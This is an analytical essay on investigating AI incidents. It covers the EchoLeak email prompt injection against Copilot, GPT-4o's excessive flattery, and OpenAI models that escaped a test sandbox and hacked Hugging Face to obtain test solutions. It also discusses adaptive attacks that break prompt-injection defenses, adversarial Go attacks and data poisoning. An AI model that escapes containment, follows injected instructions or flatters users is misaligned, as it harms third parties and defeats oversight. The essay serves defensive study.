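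- Contextual factors belong to a particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may give the agent more power than it needs, or a web page may contain hostile instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or carrying it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors produce them. An investigator who records only that an agent misunderstood its instructions has stopped too early, like one who blames only the Comair crew.

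Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed an email to make Microsoft's Copilot disclose private data. The system factors they list include scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The main contextual factor was an inbox that Copilot could read and strangers could send instructions to. They offer two possible cognitive errors: Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help with the first error but probably wouldn't help with the second. Public information isn't enough to determine which error occurred, but they list the logs and documents that could be used to find out.

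Even a developer with full access may be unable to trace a failure to one faulty change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately might not have revealed it. The case is close to Cook's description of an accident, although it wasn't a security incident.

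The framework is weaker on the organizations behind an agent. Ezell and colleagues partly model it on aviation's system for classifying accidents, in which two of the four levels are organizational influences and unsafe supervision. Their own list of factors has no heading for management or testing, so there is no obvious place to record that a company never revised its threat model. They say the list isn't exhaustive, and an investigator could add such a heading. They also accept that some factors fit more than one group, and advise choosing the one that makes a fix easier to find. So even in a framework built for many causes, how an investigator describes a cause depends partly on what they hope to change.

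#### Fault trees drawn with language models

A full CAST analysis takes a lot of work, and public databases hold many incidents. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposes using language models to process the reports and infer possible causes, which an analyst can arrange in a fault tree. The analyst could then combine the results from many incidents to see which conditions recur, and perhaps apply the same approach to hypothetical future incidents.

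The inferred causes are hypotheses, because a language model can't recover facts that the report left out. Ezell and colleagues point out that the main public databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's logs or the details of its tools. A model working from such reports could easily produce a plausible tree that omits the decisive condition. Mylius developed the proposal in a four-week course project and asks users to keep the method's shortcomings in mind.

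Leveson's more basic objection to fault trees is that engineers designed them for accidents in which components fail. It is easy to include a broken valve in a tree, but harder to include a working valve that closed at the wrong time because two teams had made different assumptions. Mylius has since also applied Leveson's approach to the most advanced AI systems, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

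#### What is still missing

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that looking for patterns across incidents requires a common way of classifying and reporting them, which the field doesn't have. Researchers also have to decide how much of a report should be fixed categories, which are easy to count, and how much should be free text, which preserves the details of how conditions combined. It isn't clear that categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be specific enough to be useful.

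The lack of data on near misses is a more serious problem if Cook is right. If a disaster needs several flaws at once, there should be many more occasions when only some of them are present, and investigators could learn from those before anyone is harmed. Other high-risk industries collect near-miss reports systematically, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Automated monitoring alone won't fill the gap. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

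### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models got out of the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on July 21 that the models had been trying to obtain the solutions to the test. The incident is unusual because the attackers were AI models. Within weeks there were several competing diagnoses, each with its own proposed fix.

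- Safeguards were off. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing risky hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It now plans stronger protections and closer monitoring during internal tests.
- Software from another company had a flaw. OpenAI said its models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in a product used in its research environment. OpenAI reported it to the vendor, and the repair is a patch.
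- The test environment was too weak. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that such a test needs complete physical separation from the internet. In the same article Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, called OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations.
- Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own. SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that the company traced the intrusion to the way its systems handled an uploaded dataset. Fixing this would protect Hugging Face, but it wouldn't stop the models from attacking someone else.
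- The models pursued the wrong goal. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The repair is to change how OpenAI trains its models.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for all defenders to have broad access to AI. This is more a proposal for the industry than an explanation of the break-in. Hugging Face already had access to some AI, having used open models to reconstruct the attack.

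The first and third diagnoses are hard to separate. OpenAI had a good reason to turn the safeguards off, because testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But that decision was safe only if the isolation held, and weak isolation would have mattered less with the safeguards on. An investigator who judged the two decisions separately could therefore find both defensible and miss the danger of combining them.

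When a dozen conditions contribute to an incident, people tend to notice the ones they know how to fix. Several of the outside experts favored repairs close to their own line of work. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, which sells cloud infrastructure, told SC Media that the incident was less about models going rogue than about infrastructure and the controls around them. He may still be right, since an agent can ignore an instruction more easily than it can override a limit outside its reach.

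Commentators disagree most sharply over whether the incident was an ordinary security failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, says it was. Engineers have known for decades that attackers eventually break out of isolated environments, and Horatau thinks OpenAI should have planned for that with more layers of defense and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, insists that the problem isn't mostly prosaic and criticizes OpenAI for thinking it is.

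Horatau and Mowshowitz could agree on everything that happened in July and still disagree about this, because their argument is largely about later models. Horatau has identified the most useful repair if good isolation can hold those models, but if they will learn to defeat it, stronger isolation only gains time and the models' goals matter more. In August, OpenAI (2026) published a technical report with planned repairs for both possibilities, including tighter confinement, regular security testing, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a centralized process for responding to incidents. These plans are consistent with accepting that the incident had several causes, although such a long list can obscure which repairs the company considers urgent.

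### Whose job it is to act

People can defend naming a root cause without believing that accidents are simple, because their best argument is practical. A report that names one cause can give one team a task and a deadline, whereas if it lists ten contributing factors, each manager can wait for somebody else to act.

Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog post that recommends CAST, unintentionally provides an example. A software service stopped responding to a customer for almost two hours. The support staff traced the problem to two settings that didn't work together and promised to block the combination. The author then began a CAST analysis and asked why an engineer could change one of the settings without consulting anyone, why one program accepted corrupted data from another, and why no alarm went off. These are better questions, but it was the support staff's answer that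 led directly to a repair. The author admits that managers may ask why investigators spend time on problems nobody can fix.

In Leveson's model, a list of causes that gives nobody a duty to act is an unfinished analysis. Each controller has a responsibility, the authority to take certain actions, and someone to whom it must account for the results. A complete analysis identifies who is responsible for every factor, and if investigators can't find anyone responsible, that absence is another cause. Leveson counts diffusion of responsibility among the factors that contributed to the explosion at the Texas City refinery, which followed years of poor maintenance.

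The reply works best within a single company. OpenAI could change its own test environment, but it could not order its supplier to write better software or tell Hugging Face how to handle uploads. No controller had authority over all three companies, unless a government took on that role. When an incident involves several companies, someone has to persuade each of them to do its part, and a report that names one main cause may be more persuasive.

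Pluralists can also rank the factors. They might put first the one that is cheapest to repair, the one whose repair would block the same attack soonest, or the systemic cause that affects the most products. This differs in practice from naming a root cause, though critics may say that the top factor is a root cause under another name. The investigator presents the ranking as a choice about costs and priorities and keeps the other factors on record, so nobody has to restart the investigation if the first repair fails. Ranking a factor first doesn't show that repairing it would have stopped the incident.

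### The copied image filter as a failure of control

A fault tree for the copied image filter could look like this:

- A customer's website shows a banned image (needs **all** of the following)
  - The filter allows some slightly altered banned images
  - The attacker can find such an alteration (needs **any one** of the following)
    - By practicing on a copy built through the API
    - By uploading trial images to a customer's website
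  - Nobody else checks the image before it appears

The tree has two minimal cut sets. The filter's sensitivity and the lack of a second check appear in both, but the copying appears in only one. That counts against treating the open API as the sole cause, though the API still matters because the copy was the easier route. The tree also doesn't show differences of degree. Training against L2 changes would have reduced the number of altered images that got through, perhaps by a lot, but the first condition would probably still have been true.

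Investigators using CAST would then ask what the people responsible had believed. Suppose the engineers who trained the filter said they had left out the L2 test because no outsider had the model's internals. Suppose the sales team said it had set no query limit because customers paid for each picture, so heavy use brought in more money. Both decisions are understandable. But the engineers' assumption was safe only if outsiders couldn't build a good copy of the model. By allowing unlimited queries, the sales team had made copying easy without knowing that anyone relied on it being hard. The websites published whatever the filter allowed because they had paid for it to avoid checking pictures themselves.

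In that case the company's most useful long-term repair might be to put one person in charge of the threat model, with the authority to block any API change that contradicts it. This would also protect the company's other products and answer the complaint that a list of causes leaves nobody responsible. It would not stop the attacker, who already has a working copy and a set of images that pass, so the company would have to deal with those first, probably by retraining or replacing the filter.

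## Would removing the named cause have prevented the incident?

Anyone who names a root cause for the copied image filter is predicting what would have happened if the company had had a sturdier filter, a fuller test plan or a stricter API. Under the standard legal test for such claims, as stated in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A.

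Suppose that the websites would have quickly banned anyone who uploaded trial images, so the attacker could practice only on a copy built through the API. Suppose also that an L2 test would have led the company to retrain the filter, which would then have blocked the altered images. In that case, a less sensitive design, the L2 test or a strict query limit would each have prevented the incident, so all three conditions pass the but-for test. Many others pass too, including the websites' decision to publish images without checking them. An investigator can use the but-for test to discard irrelevant conditions, but not to choose among the relevant ones.

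The test can also reject real causes. Suppose the company had left the trained model in an unprotected file on a public server, and the attacker built a copy through the open API while an accomplice downloaded the file. Either model was enough to find the alterations. Fixing only one lapse would still have left them the other model, so neither lapse passes the test. An investigator who applied it strictly would have to report that neither lapse had given them a model to practice on.

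### Causes with a backup

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by describing an event with variables and equations. For the filter, let each condition equal 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent:

copy = max(open API, unprotected file)

incident = min(fragile design, missing test, copy)

The maximum is 1 if either route was open, and the minimum is 1 only if everything in the brackets is 1. A condition is an actual cause of the incident if it meets three requirements:

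1. The condition and the incident both occurred.
2. There is some way to change the other conditions so that the incident depends on this one. Those changes must not prevent the incident while this condition remains.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. If lighting a match caused a fire, "lighting a match and sneezing" doesn't qualify.

If the company had protected the file, the incident would still have happened with the API open, but not with it closed. The open API is therefore an actual cause. If the company had closed the API instead, the same reasoning shows that the unprotected file is also an actual cause.

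Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces this yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other conditions that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. A condition that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them changes the result. In an 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

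| Condition | Copy available only through the API | Copy available through the API or the file |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile design | 1/(0 + 1) = 1 | 1/(0 + 1) = 1 |
| Missing L2 test | 1/(0 + 1) = 1 | 1/(0 + 1) = 1 |
| Open API | 1/(0 + 1) = 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Unprotected file | – | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |

In this example, *k* + 1 is the number of repairs the company would have had to make, including the repair of the condition itself. A score of 1/2 for the open API therefore means that closing it would have prevented the incident only if the company had also protected the file. That doesn't excuse leaving the API open. The scores aren't shares of the blame, since several conditions can score 1 at once.

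*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did.

The scores change if the attacker worked alone and never looked for the file because the API was enough. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw has a responsibility of 0, and so would the unprotected file. The open API scores 1 if the investigator accepts the possibility that the attacker would have failed to find the file after the company closed the API. If that seems too unlikely to consider, the investigator has to imagine the file protected as well, and the API scores 1/2. Although the file played no part in this incident, the company might still have lost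 its model if it had closed only the API. Correctly identifying the cause of an incident therefore doesn't establish that removing it would have prevented the loss.

Halpern's 2015 paper revises the definition so that an investigator may hold other conditions as they actually were but may not change them. Under this definition, if the attacker and the accomplice both obtained the model, the open API and the unprotected file together form a single cause, and each is only part of it. This wording may be more useful for an incident report because the company can see that it needs to deal with both.

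In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company passes the but-for test, but if it takes 50, neither does. If it takes 80, only the company that dumped 100 is a cause under the revised definition, although Halpern isn't sure that is right, since the other would usually count as a contributing cause in law. The same problem arises if someone copies a model through two accounts, one supplying 100,000 answers and the other 60,000. Whether banning the smaller account would have prevented the copying depends on how many answers the copy needed, which the investigator can only estimate.

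Investigators still need judgment, because they have to choose the model's variables. Halpern and Pearl point out that a condition left in the background of a model, like the oxygen in a fire, can't be a cause in that model. An investigator who leaves the filter's sensitivity in the background will therefore never find it to be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective in this respect. The equations at least let two investigators see where they disagree.

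### Why investigators pick different conditions

People seldom want a list of every actual cause. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that norms guide which alternatives people consider, and that people judge causes by those alternatives. These norms can be statistical (what usually happens) or evaluative (what ought to happen). Their evidence includes a story in which a receptionist's desk runs out of pens after an administrative assistant, who is allowed to take pens, and a professor, who is supposed to buy their own, each take one. Both contributed equally to the shortage, but people mostly say the professor caused it.

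*Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, Bello and colleagues) reports the same preference in people who watched videos and judged what would cause a future outcome. Naming a root cause is also partly a prediction, so this preference probably affects it too.

Norms matter even more when the supposed cause is an omission. If a plant dies for lack of water, everyone failed to water it, but people blame the neighbor who had promised to. The filter company's customers and competitors didn't run an L2 test on the filter either, but the company's omission stands out because testing the filter was its job.

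Investigators with different backgrounds can agree on the facts and still name different causes. A machine-learning researcher who knows that nearly all image classifiers are sensitive to small changes may regard the filter's sensitivity as normal and the missing test as the fault. A security engineer who is used to limits on every account may notice the open API first. Someone from a company where people review all doubtful images may find it strange that no person checked the filter's decision.

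Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) combines the formal definition of a cause with a theory of what normally happens, to fix cases where the definition had clashed with most people's intuitions. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a condition's degree of responsibility can depend on how the investigator ranks situations by normality, so two investigators could use the same equations and calculate different degrees of responsibility.

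Treating the abnormal condition as the main cause is often sensible, since other companies operate without it and a fix is probably available. This works badly when a whole industry shares a bad practice, because the practice then looks normal. An investigator who names a main cause should say which norm it violated.

### What running the missing test would have changed

A redesigned filter or a limited API would have changed what the attacker could do. A test would only have changed what the company knew. For the missing L2 test to pass the but-for test, four things must be true:

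1. The test would have been strong enough to reveal the weakness.
2. The company would have acted on the result.
3. It would have finished the repair before the attacker arrived.
4. The repair would have stopped this attacker.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities of these steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, each given the steps before it. The probability that the test would have prevented the incident is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.32, even though each step is at least as likely as not.

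The company could have acted on a bad test result without improving the model, for example by warning its customers, adding human reviewers or postponing the sale. An investigator who blames the missing test should therefore say what the company would have done with the result. Galinkin recommends penetration testing, in which testers attack a system as an outsider would. He accepts that even the best mitigation can't prevent every compromise, so he also plans for detection and response.

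The fourth step is the hardest to judge. For instance, the best photograph classifiers were still wrong more than half the time after training against several norms at once. Attackers can also change their attack after a system is repaired, which researchers have studied most thoroughly in the board game Go.

### Repairing KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its defeats aren't security incidents, but Go is well suited to testing whether removing a named cause prevents further failures, because an opponent can only place stones or pass, and researchers can play thousands of games against each repaired version.

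In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could query KataGo's neural network without limit but couldn't read its parameters, much like an attacker with unlimited API access. One of them, the passing program, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, even though amateurs could easily beat the passing program. It won by making KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the passing program was ahead on points.

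The researchers then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The program that had exploited early passing lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. Removing early passing would therefore have prevented the earlier defeats.

Next, the researchers trained a new program against the repaired KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This ring program won 95.7% of its games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. None of the wins came from early passing, and KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The ring program also beat the unrepaired KataGo in 97.3% of games. The weakness had therefore been there from the start, and the passing rule hadn't created it.

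KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023, the original ring-capturing program could not win any of 50 games against a new version of KataGo. After Wang and colleagues trained the ring-capturing program further, it won 47% of its games, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs to KataGo against attackers. The first was training on more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving. The third was a different type of neural network. The table gives the attackers' win rates.

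| Repair | Experiment | Attacker trained before the repair | Attacker trained against the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 47% |
| More training on ring positions | Tseng and colleagues | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Tseng and colleagues | Less than 10% | 81% |
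| New type of network | Tseng and colleagues | 2.5% | 78% |

The table can't be used to rank the repairs because KataGo's search settings varied. But it shows that every repair would have looked successful if tested only against the old attacker.

The repairs still made attacks require more computation. The ring program took about 109 times as much computation to train as the passing program, partly because it also had to beat a KataGo that searched ahead. After the nine rounds, the attacker that won 81% of games against a lightly searching KataGo won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another attacker, trained for longer with about a quarter of the computation used to train the defender, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

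Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players could handle them about as easily as the original. The exception won 91% of games against the December 2023 version by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A company could face either kind of attack after a repair. If the new attack is a variant of the old one, the repair was too narrow, but if it uses a separate weakness, the diagnosis of the old attack may have been correct.

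*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a study of software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. Successful attacks on the original weak point fell by 96%, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point and concentrated on it.

#### Testing a diagnosis that blames design

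KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighboring areas. The program's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players with enough search, but still lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker that they had trained further against it.

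Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause, because the defeats continued after they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. Each type of network may have the weakness for its own reasons, but that seems less likely because the original ring program, which had not been trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it despite playing too badly to beat amateurs. The researchers now suspect self-play, the practice of training a program only against itself, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would fix the problem.

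This experiment is a good model for settling disputes about design. Before it, an investigator could have blamed the convolutional network, citing a plausible mechanism and an expert's support. The result would have surprised Bieringer and colleagues less, since they regard AI weaknesses as generally independent of the model.

### Repairs to language models

The same pattern appears in defenses for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new tests used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defense, and more than 90% of these succeeded against most of the defenses.

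Some of the defenses added instructions telling the model which text to trust. Attack success rates against these defenses were as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defense, MetaSecAlign, trained a model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it from 2% to 96%. Separate detectors that screened text for attacks did little better, although one held the rate to 71%. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every defense they tried.

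Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were more interested in whether a defense could fail than in how much computing an attack would take. An investigator needs to know whether the defense would have stopped the attacker in a particular incident. A detector that a well-funded team can defeat might still have done so, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

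Later work with different methods found smaller but similar gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attacks on a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defenses, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defenses against more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But its task was fairly narrow, and code can't as easily recognize a harmful answer that contains no known secret.

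*AutoDojo* (2026) explains that retraining a detector may not be enough, because an attacker can repeat the same search against the retrained detector and keep whatever still gets through. The designs that resisted attacks best in its tests were CaMeL, which separates the planning model from untrusted text, and ROPE. Both restrict where the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email, may come from, so they don't need to recognize hostile text.

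Developers have also started to include the adaptive attacker in training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside the models it attacks. Once the defenders learn to resist one strategy, the attacker moves on to another, and the more complex attacks appear later. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that some attack methods work less well on large recent models, and that the newest models have nearly reached the top score in a public arena built from a prompt injection competition. But a high score in a known arena isn't enough to show that a repair will last, because many of the twelve defenses also scored almost perfectly before anyone designed attacks specifically for them.

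### Diagnoses that survive a changing attacker

A diagnosis that names one untested attack tends to explain only the incident that already happened. The company can train the filter against the attacker's L2 changes and probably stop most of those images, but someone with the same resources may soon find others that get through. The repair is worthwhile if it makes attacks sufficiently harder, but similar attacks remain possible, so it doesn't justify calling the missing test a root cause.

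Attributing an incident to a model's internal design is easy, but accepting that diagnosis without an experiment is risky. The diagnoses that have held up best led to repairs that removed something the attacker needed, such as KataGo's ability to pass too early or a language model's ability to act on a stranger's instructions. These repairs protect only the part of the system they cover. After the KataGo rule was added, KataGo still lost 95.7% of games through an unrelated weakness. By the same standard, blaming the open API is convincing only if a stricter API would have kept the attacker from getting a usable copy by any route, including extra accounts and trial uploads.

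### An experiment to settle the dispute

The company could test the competing diagnoses of the copied image filter by building several versions of the filter, each with one repair, and keeping the original for comparison. It would then take these steps:

1. Send the attacker's original images to every version.
2. Give a new team of attackers the same goal, time and money as the real attacker. Tell them about the repair, and have them start without a copy of the filter.
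3. Try the new team's successful images on the original filter too, to learn whether the repair introduced the weakness they used.
4. Measure how many harmless images each version blocks and how long customers have to wait.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented, and give the share of banned images that get through.

| Version of the filter | Original attacker's images | New team's images |
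|---|---|---|
| No repair | 60% | 60% |
| Training against L2 changes | 5% | 40% |
| Strict query limit | 60% | 15% |
| People check images from new accounts | 2% | 2% |

For the missing test, the 40% is a better estimate than the 5% of what would have happened, because the original attacker designed those images for a filter without L2 training and would have designed different ones for a filter with it. The query limit makes a large difference to a team that has to start from nothing, although it looks useless against the original images because the attacker has already finished with the API. With these results, the missing test would be a weak candidate for the root cause, the open API a fairly strong one, and the lack of a human check the strongest.

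The company should also test the repairs together. If there were two ways to get a copy, closing only one would change nothing, so the company would have to test a version with both closed to see that they mattered.

The company should choose the new team's budget carefully because it affects the result. Attackers with unlimited resources might defeat every version, so the test would support no diagnosis, while too small a budget would make every repair look good. The company could run the experiment at several budgets and report how much each repair adds to the cost of an attack. People who disagree about the root cause may then find that they were assuming different attackers.

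A repair can also pass a test by luck. If an attacker wins none of 50 games, a 95% confidence interval still allows for a true win rate of about 7%. With no wins in 1,000 games, the upper limit is about 0.4%, and at that rate someone who uploads a thousand images could still get several through. Nasr and colleagues add that experiments can fail to break a defense but can't prove it robust. The harder the new team tried to break the repair, then, the more their failure supports the diagnosis.

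If an incident doesn't happen again in the year after a repair, that is weak evidence that the company found the cause, unless it knows that capable attackers tried the filter again and failed. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee after the assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives, but most people wouldn't credit the antidote. Similarly, the repair may not be why the incident hasn't happened again.

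## What investigators can learn from the evidence they can reach

The experiment proposed for the copied image filter works only if the company still has the original filter, the attacker's images and a good idea of what the attacker did. Many investigators have less. If their evidence fits several causes equally well, they may be unable to tell which one caused the incident, however carefully they define a cause.

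Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigators' conclusions depend above all on what they can examine. They distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights, its training data and the records of its training. The model's owner usually has it.
- Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model typically has this level, which is the most common in practice.
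- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behavior visible from outside, such as timing. Regulators and outside response teams often start here.

Investigators often have a mixture of access levels, such as access to the weights but not the training data. At every level, an investigation has four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it so that others can trust it is unaltered, analyzing it, and reporting the findings. A gap in an early phase carries through to the later ones. For example, investigators can't analyze a prompt if it wasn't saved.

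### One fraud and three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their model with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant can search a store of documents, read customers' past conversations, and carry out transactions that pass certain policy checks. Over several weeks, it steers customers toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorized transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model (to train it further for a particular purpose), corrupted an entry in the document store, or injected a prompt. A model update or weak controls on the transaction tool could also explain the assistant's behavior.

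| Investigator | Evidence available | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples are linked to the steering | High |
| Advice firm (grey-box) | Prompts, logs, document store, records of tool use and policy checks | The suspicious document doesn't reproduce the steering by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
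| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The assistant's harmful behavior is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The regulator has to work with a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and findings about the surrogate may not hold for the original. The regulator also learns that the provider has updated the original model since the incident.

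Even the better-placed investigators could overstate their findings. If the policy checks ran as configured and an unauthorized transaction still went through, the configuration may have been too weak, which a report that stopped at the poisoned data would miss. The provider also has an interest in the outcome, because it may be to blame for accepting the poisoned data. Neither of the others can check its analysis. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across a set of real investigations.

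### Why the evidence is missing or ambiguous

Investigators often want to reproduce an incident, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the application usually picks one partly at random. Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 2% of replies to one question. An investigator who asks the question 50 times has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of never seeing the recommendation, and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the assistant behaved properly. The result can also depend on the retrieved documents, the state of the tools and which of several models the provider routed the request to.

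Silent updates are a problem for investigators who don't have a copy of the model. In an ordinary computer crime, an investigator can copy a disk and examine it for years, but a provider can change or retire a model during an investigation. Tests on the new version may show nothing about the old one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record linking an output to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it, and list its absence as a gap in current practice.

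Some evidence disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, and the table lists seven of them, starting with the shortest-lived.

| Evidence | How investigators can lose it | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intermediate calculations, in processor memory | New calculations overwrite it during or between requests | Almost nobody, even with recording set up beforehand |
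| The full text given to the model, including retrieved documents | It goes when the request ends, unless the operator logs it | The operator, if it kept a log |
| Messages and tool calls in transit | They pass unrecorded unless monitoring is already running | The operator, if it was monitoring |
| Request and response logs | The operator may never have turned logging on | The operator |
| The document store | It changes whenever someone adds or removes documents | The operator |
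| Weights | They are fairly stable | The provider |
| Training data and its history | It is the most stable | The original developer |

Losing the intermediate calculations matters less if the full text survives, because anyone with the weights can rerun the model on that text and get nearly the same calculations. But the operator has the text and the provider has the weights, so they have to cooperate to do this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the party harmed first often can't get the evidence that best explains an incident.

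Several causes can also look the same from outside. Suppose the regulator considers poisoned training data and a planted document equally likely, and thinks either would produce the steering with a probability of 0.9. Seeing the steering leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because evidence multiplies the odds between two causes by the ratio of its probabilities under each, here 0.9/0.9 = 1. The firm can learn more by removing the document and asking the same questions again. Suppose the steering would continue with a probability of 0.9 if the training data were to blame, but 0.05 if the document were. If it continues, the odds become 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1, in favor of the training data.

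Legal 500 notes that a compromised model's outputs shift in subtle, statistical ways that are hard to distinguish from normal drift. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want investigators to consider that a model working normally may have produced the harmful output without an attack.

### What the model's internals can establish

With white-box access, an investigator can try to find out which training examples led to an output. The most direct method is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values. If those values are 2, 4 and 12, it predicts 6, and without the 12 it would predict 3. The standard influence estimate is that removing the 12 lowers the prediction by (12 − 6)/3 = 2, to 4. This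 method correctly identifies the 12 as the most influential value but understates its effect.

This error shrinks as the simple model gets more data, but large neural networks need further approximations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that attribution in large models is often sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently, and they advise treating the results as indicators rather than proof of a cause. This advice is hard to reconcile with the "high confidence" they give the provider's attribution in the financial case. The provider could better justify that confidence by retraining the model without the suspect examples and showing that the steering stops.

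Comparing the model's weights with those of a known good version can show whether somebody changed or replaced the model. If they are identical, an investigator can rule out tampering after the good version was saved, but not poisoned training data that had already shaped both versions. If they differ, the investigator still has to find out what the difference does, because ordinary fine-tuning can also change many weights.

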